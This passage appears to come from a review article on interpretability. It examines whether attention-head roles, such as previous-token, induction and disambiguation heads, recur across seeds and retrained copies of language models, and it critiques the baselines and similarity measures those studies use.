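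In an eight-layer model, average head stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The deeper models all had a similar dip around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in models with more layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, so most of the dip doesn't come from heads that moved to another layer.

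Stability also fell sharply as the team lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. It rose in the deeper models when the team switched the training algorithm from Adam to AdamW. AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The models predicted text about equally well with either algorithm.

The team suspect that large weights make heads unstable, because layers with larger query weights tended to have lower stability. In the eight-layer models, the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. (They also list correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models, but these are meaningless, since any two points lie on a straight line.)

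### How much similarity to expect by chance

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. Bali and colleagues give no such baseline, and for short prompts it can't be close to zero. Early tokens have few tokens to attend to, so any two heads will partly agree there. A head that attends to a single token at each position and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a similarity of

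$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}}$$

on a prompt of *n* tokens.

| Prompt length | Previous-token head and first-token head | Any single-token head and an evenly spread one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The similarity of unrelated heads drops steeply over the prompt lengths the team tested. The team attributes the fall in stability to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. That may be right, but stability would fall somewhat even if heads had equally good counterparts at every length.

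Weight decay can also make heads look more alike across training runs than they are. It shrinks the query weights, which tends to produce smaller scores and therefore more evenly spread attention, and evenly spread attention maps resemble one another whatever the heads do. If maps from models trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay, are more similar across runs, the cause may be more reproducible training or just more evenly spread attention.

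Taking the best match raises the baseline further, just as picking the best of 144 heads inflates that head's measured accuracy. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) analyze this effect for comparisons between whole layers of different models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The effect grows with the number of comparisons, so a head with 16 candidates tends to get a higher best-match score by chance than one with eight. Bali and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare matching within a layer and across layers, but they don't correct for it.

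The paper's closest thing to a baseline is a separate measure of how much each head resembles the others in its layer. This resemblance, much like stability, is high in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle. An early head may therefore have a good match in another copy because almost any head in that layer would match it. Several heads can also share one match. If the anchor has three previous-token heads and the other copy has only one, all three score close to 1.

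*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter procedure for neurons in feed-forward networks. It also measured each neuron's correlation with its best match in other seeds, but then subtracted the best correlation found among random mixtures of a layer's neurons. If a neuron's best correlation were 0.80 and random mixtures reached 0.25, its excess would be 0.55. Only about 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium and 4% in GPT-2 small had an excess above 0.5. These percentages aren't comparable with the stability of heads, but subtracting a similar baseline would make the heads' scores much easier to interpret.

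Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs. For heads, this would mean comparing one head's map of a prompt with the other heads' maps of a different prompt of the same length, and again keeping the best match. A previous-token head would score as high as before, because its map is the same for every text. For any other head, the difference between the real and the shuffled score would measure how much of the match depends on the words.

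The score also ignores what heads write, so even a perfect score would show only that two heads read from the same places. No baseline can fix this. The team still had good reason to compare attention maps, because a map's rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every copy of the model, whereas directions in the residual stream have no fixed meaning from one copy to the next.

### Unstable heads and the residual stream

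Bali and colleagues conclude that in deeper layers, less stable heads matter more than other heads in the same layer. They zeroed each head of the anchor model, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated the damage with stability within each layer. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, but the team describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy". In a layer of eight heads, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. Zeroing one head at a time also underestimates the importance of heads that other heads can compensate for. The finding is worth following up, but it doesn't establish that the most important heads are the hardest to reproduce.

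They also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, which makes sense because copies could divide a computation among their heads in different ways and get the same sum. But they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that are similar to each other in one model are also similar in the other. CKA scores and cosine similarities between maps are on different scales, so a higher number for the residual stream doesn't by itself mean it is more stable.

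As Gröger and colleagues show, CKA also stays above zero for unrelated data, by an amount that grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. The smaller models have 512 dimensions and the team used 100 prompts, so this amount could be large if each prompt supplied only a few samples. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects in comparisons between vision and language models, most of the apparent convergence on measures like CKA disappeared.

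### Consistent timing, inconsistent places

Trott avoided the matching problem by choosing a role in advance and looking for it in every model. The role was attending to the previous token, and the score was a head's average attention to it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \alpha_h(i,\, i-1)$$

Trott used ten English stories to test Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds per size. For each model, Trott tracked the highest score of any head across 16 training checkpoints.

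Previous-token heads appeared early in training in every model, at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). The curves of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of models of different sizes 0.95. High correlations are expected here, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same time will be strongly correlated. The released checkpoints around that time are also far apart (steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000), so they could miss differences of hundreds of steps in when the heads formed.

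Larger models reached higher scores. This may partly reflect selection, since the largest has 384 heads to choose from and the smallest only 24.

Trott describes the heads as systematic in when they appear but not in where. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little consistency in location between model sizes. Trott measured only attention and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what the heads contribute to predictions.

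Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied heads that may help Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", and a head could help the model distinguish them by attending from "lamb" to the word before it. They measured how well the distances between a model's vectors for such words matched human judgments of how related the meanings were. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 increased their attention to the disambiguating word during training, just as this match improved.

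Changing the sentences showed how narrow the roles were. When the researchers inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". Neither generalized well to sentences in which a verb or another noun determined the meaning. Still, making both heads' attention uniform reduced the match with human judgments more than doing the same to other heads in the layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, some heads generalized to all the changed sentences, but disabling them had very little effect.

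The researchers then repeated the attention measurements in nine seeds of the smallest model. In every seed, the largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is weaker evidence for a recurring disambiguation head than it seems, because the researchers tested the seeds only on the original sentences, in which the disambiguating word comes immediately before the noun. A plain previous-token head would also score high on these. Trott had found previous-token heads in the same two layers of the same nine models, so the two studies may well have measured the same heads. The researchers ran both the ablations and the tests that could separate the two roles only on the original copy of the model.

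In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's initial weights determine where heads form. They trained a 144-head model three times from the same random weights, changing only the token vectors, the order of the data and the tokenizer. They then repeated this starting from weights already trained on English. In both cases they looked for heads with the same layer and number.

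| Initial weights | Role | Heads with the role in any run | In all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Previous-token | 10 | 0 |
| Random | Induction | 12 | 0 |
| Trained on English | Previous-token | 6 | 2 |
| Trained on English | Induction | 4 | 3 |

The three runs started from the same random weights and formed an average of four induction heads each, but no two runs had one in the same place. Once a model had formed its induction heads, they mostly stayed in place when the researchers replaced its vocabulary and trained it on new text. Claims about what a model's heads do may therefore still hold for versions that others have trained further. This fits the earlier finding that the same three heads did most of the word matching in four fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa.

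### Different numbers of heads for one task

Copies of a model can also differ in how many heads they use for a task. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares four seeds of a two-layer model. All four have at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but some have two of each.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found larger differences on the indirect-object task, in which the model has to pick "Mary" over "John". They looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient to carry the answer in each of ten copies of Pythia-160M that differ only in their random seed. To test a set, they replaced its outputs at the last token with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred that other answer on more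 than 90% of prompts.

All ten copies solved the task with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was enough in two copies, two heads in four copies, and three heads in three copies. In the last copy, the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five heads. The 90% cutoff exaggerates some of these differences, because a head that succeeds on 89% of prompts counts as insufficient. But the cutoff can't explain why the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one copy and on 23.6% in another.

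The number of heads needed also changed within a single run. In the copy the team followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Meanwhile, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five. Researchers who studied an earlier checkpoint would have reported a different mechanism for the same behavior.

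Researchers first traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, which is the best-known example but is not typical of its architecture. It needs three heads, while five other models with the same architecture need two each. Those five come from a later replication of GPT-2, so the training recipe may explain the difference rather than the seed.

### The same function or the same head

The claim that head 8-10 in BERT-base finds direct objects is about one set of weights. Researchers can test it with new sentences and with interventions on those weights, and results from a retrained copy cannot refute it. Such a claim is enough for anyone who wants to monitor or edit one particular model.

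The claim that models like BERT have heads for direct objects requires the function to recur, but not in the same head. Trott calls shared function the minimal standard for saying that two models have the same circuit, and treats matching positions or timing as additional evidence. By that standard, previous-token and induction heads are well supported, since they appear repeatedly across seeds. The best direct-object head in BERT-large is about as accurate as the one in BERT-base, though RoBERTa's is clearly worse. The seed studies described here mostly cover simpler roles, based on position or repetition, and can't show how often a role such as copy suppression would reappear after retraining.

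An experiment by Fittschen and colleagues supports the focus on function. They wrote an induction circuit by hand into a model with random weights. After training on 30 million words, the model had a perplexity of 70.5, nearly the same as the 70.9 reached by a model that started from weights trained on English. Models that started from purely random weights reached 88.4. The early advantage apparently came from having an induction circuit, not from the particular heads that had learned it.

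Finding the same function in every training run is not enough to support claims about how a model is organized. A diagram with three name movers in the last layers describes GPT-2 small, but results from Pythia suggest that a retrained copy could need a different diagram. Conclusions about the data have the same problem. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data about a disease. If a circuit in that model seems to reveal how the disease works, but models trained from other seeds predict equally well without it, the circuit may reflect only how that one training run turned out.
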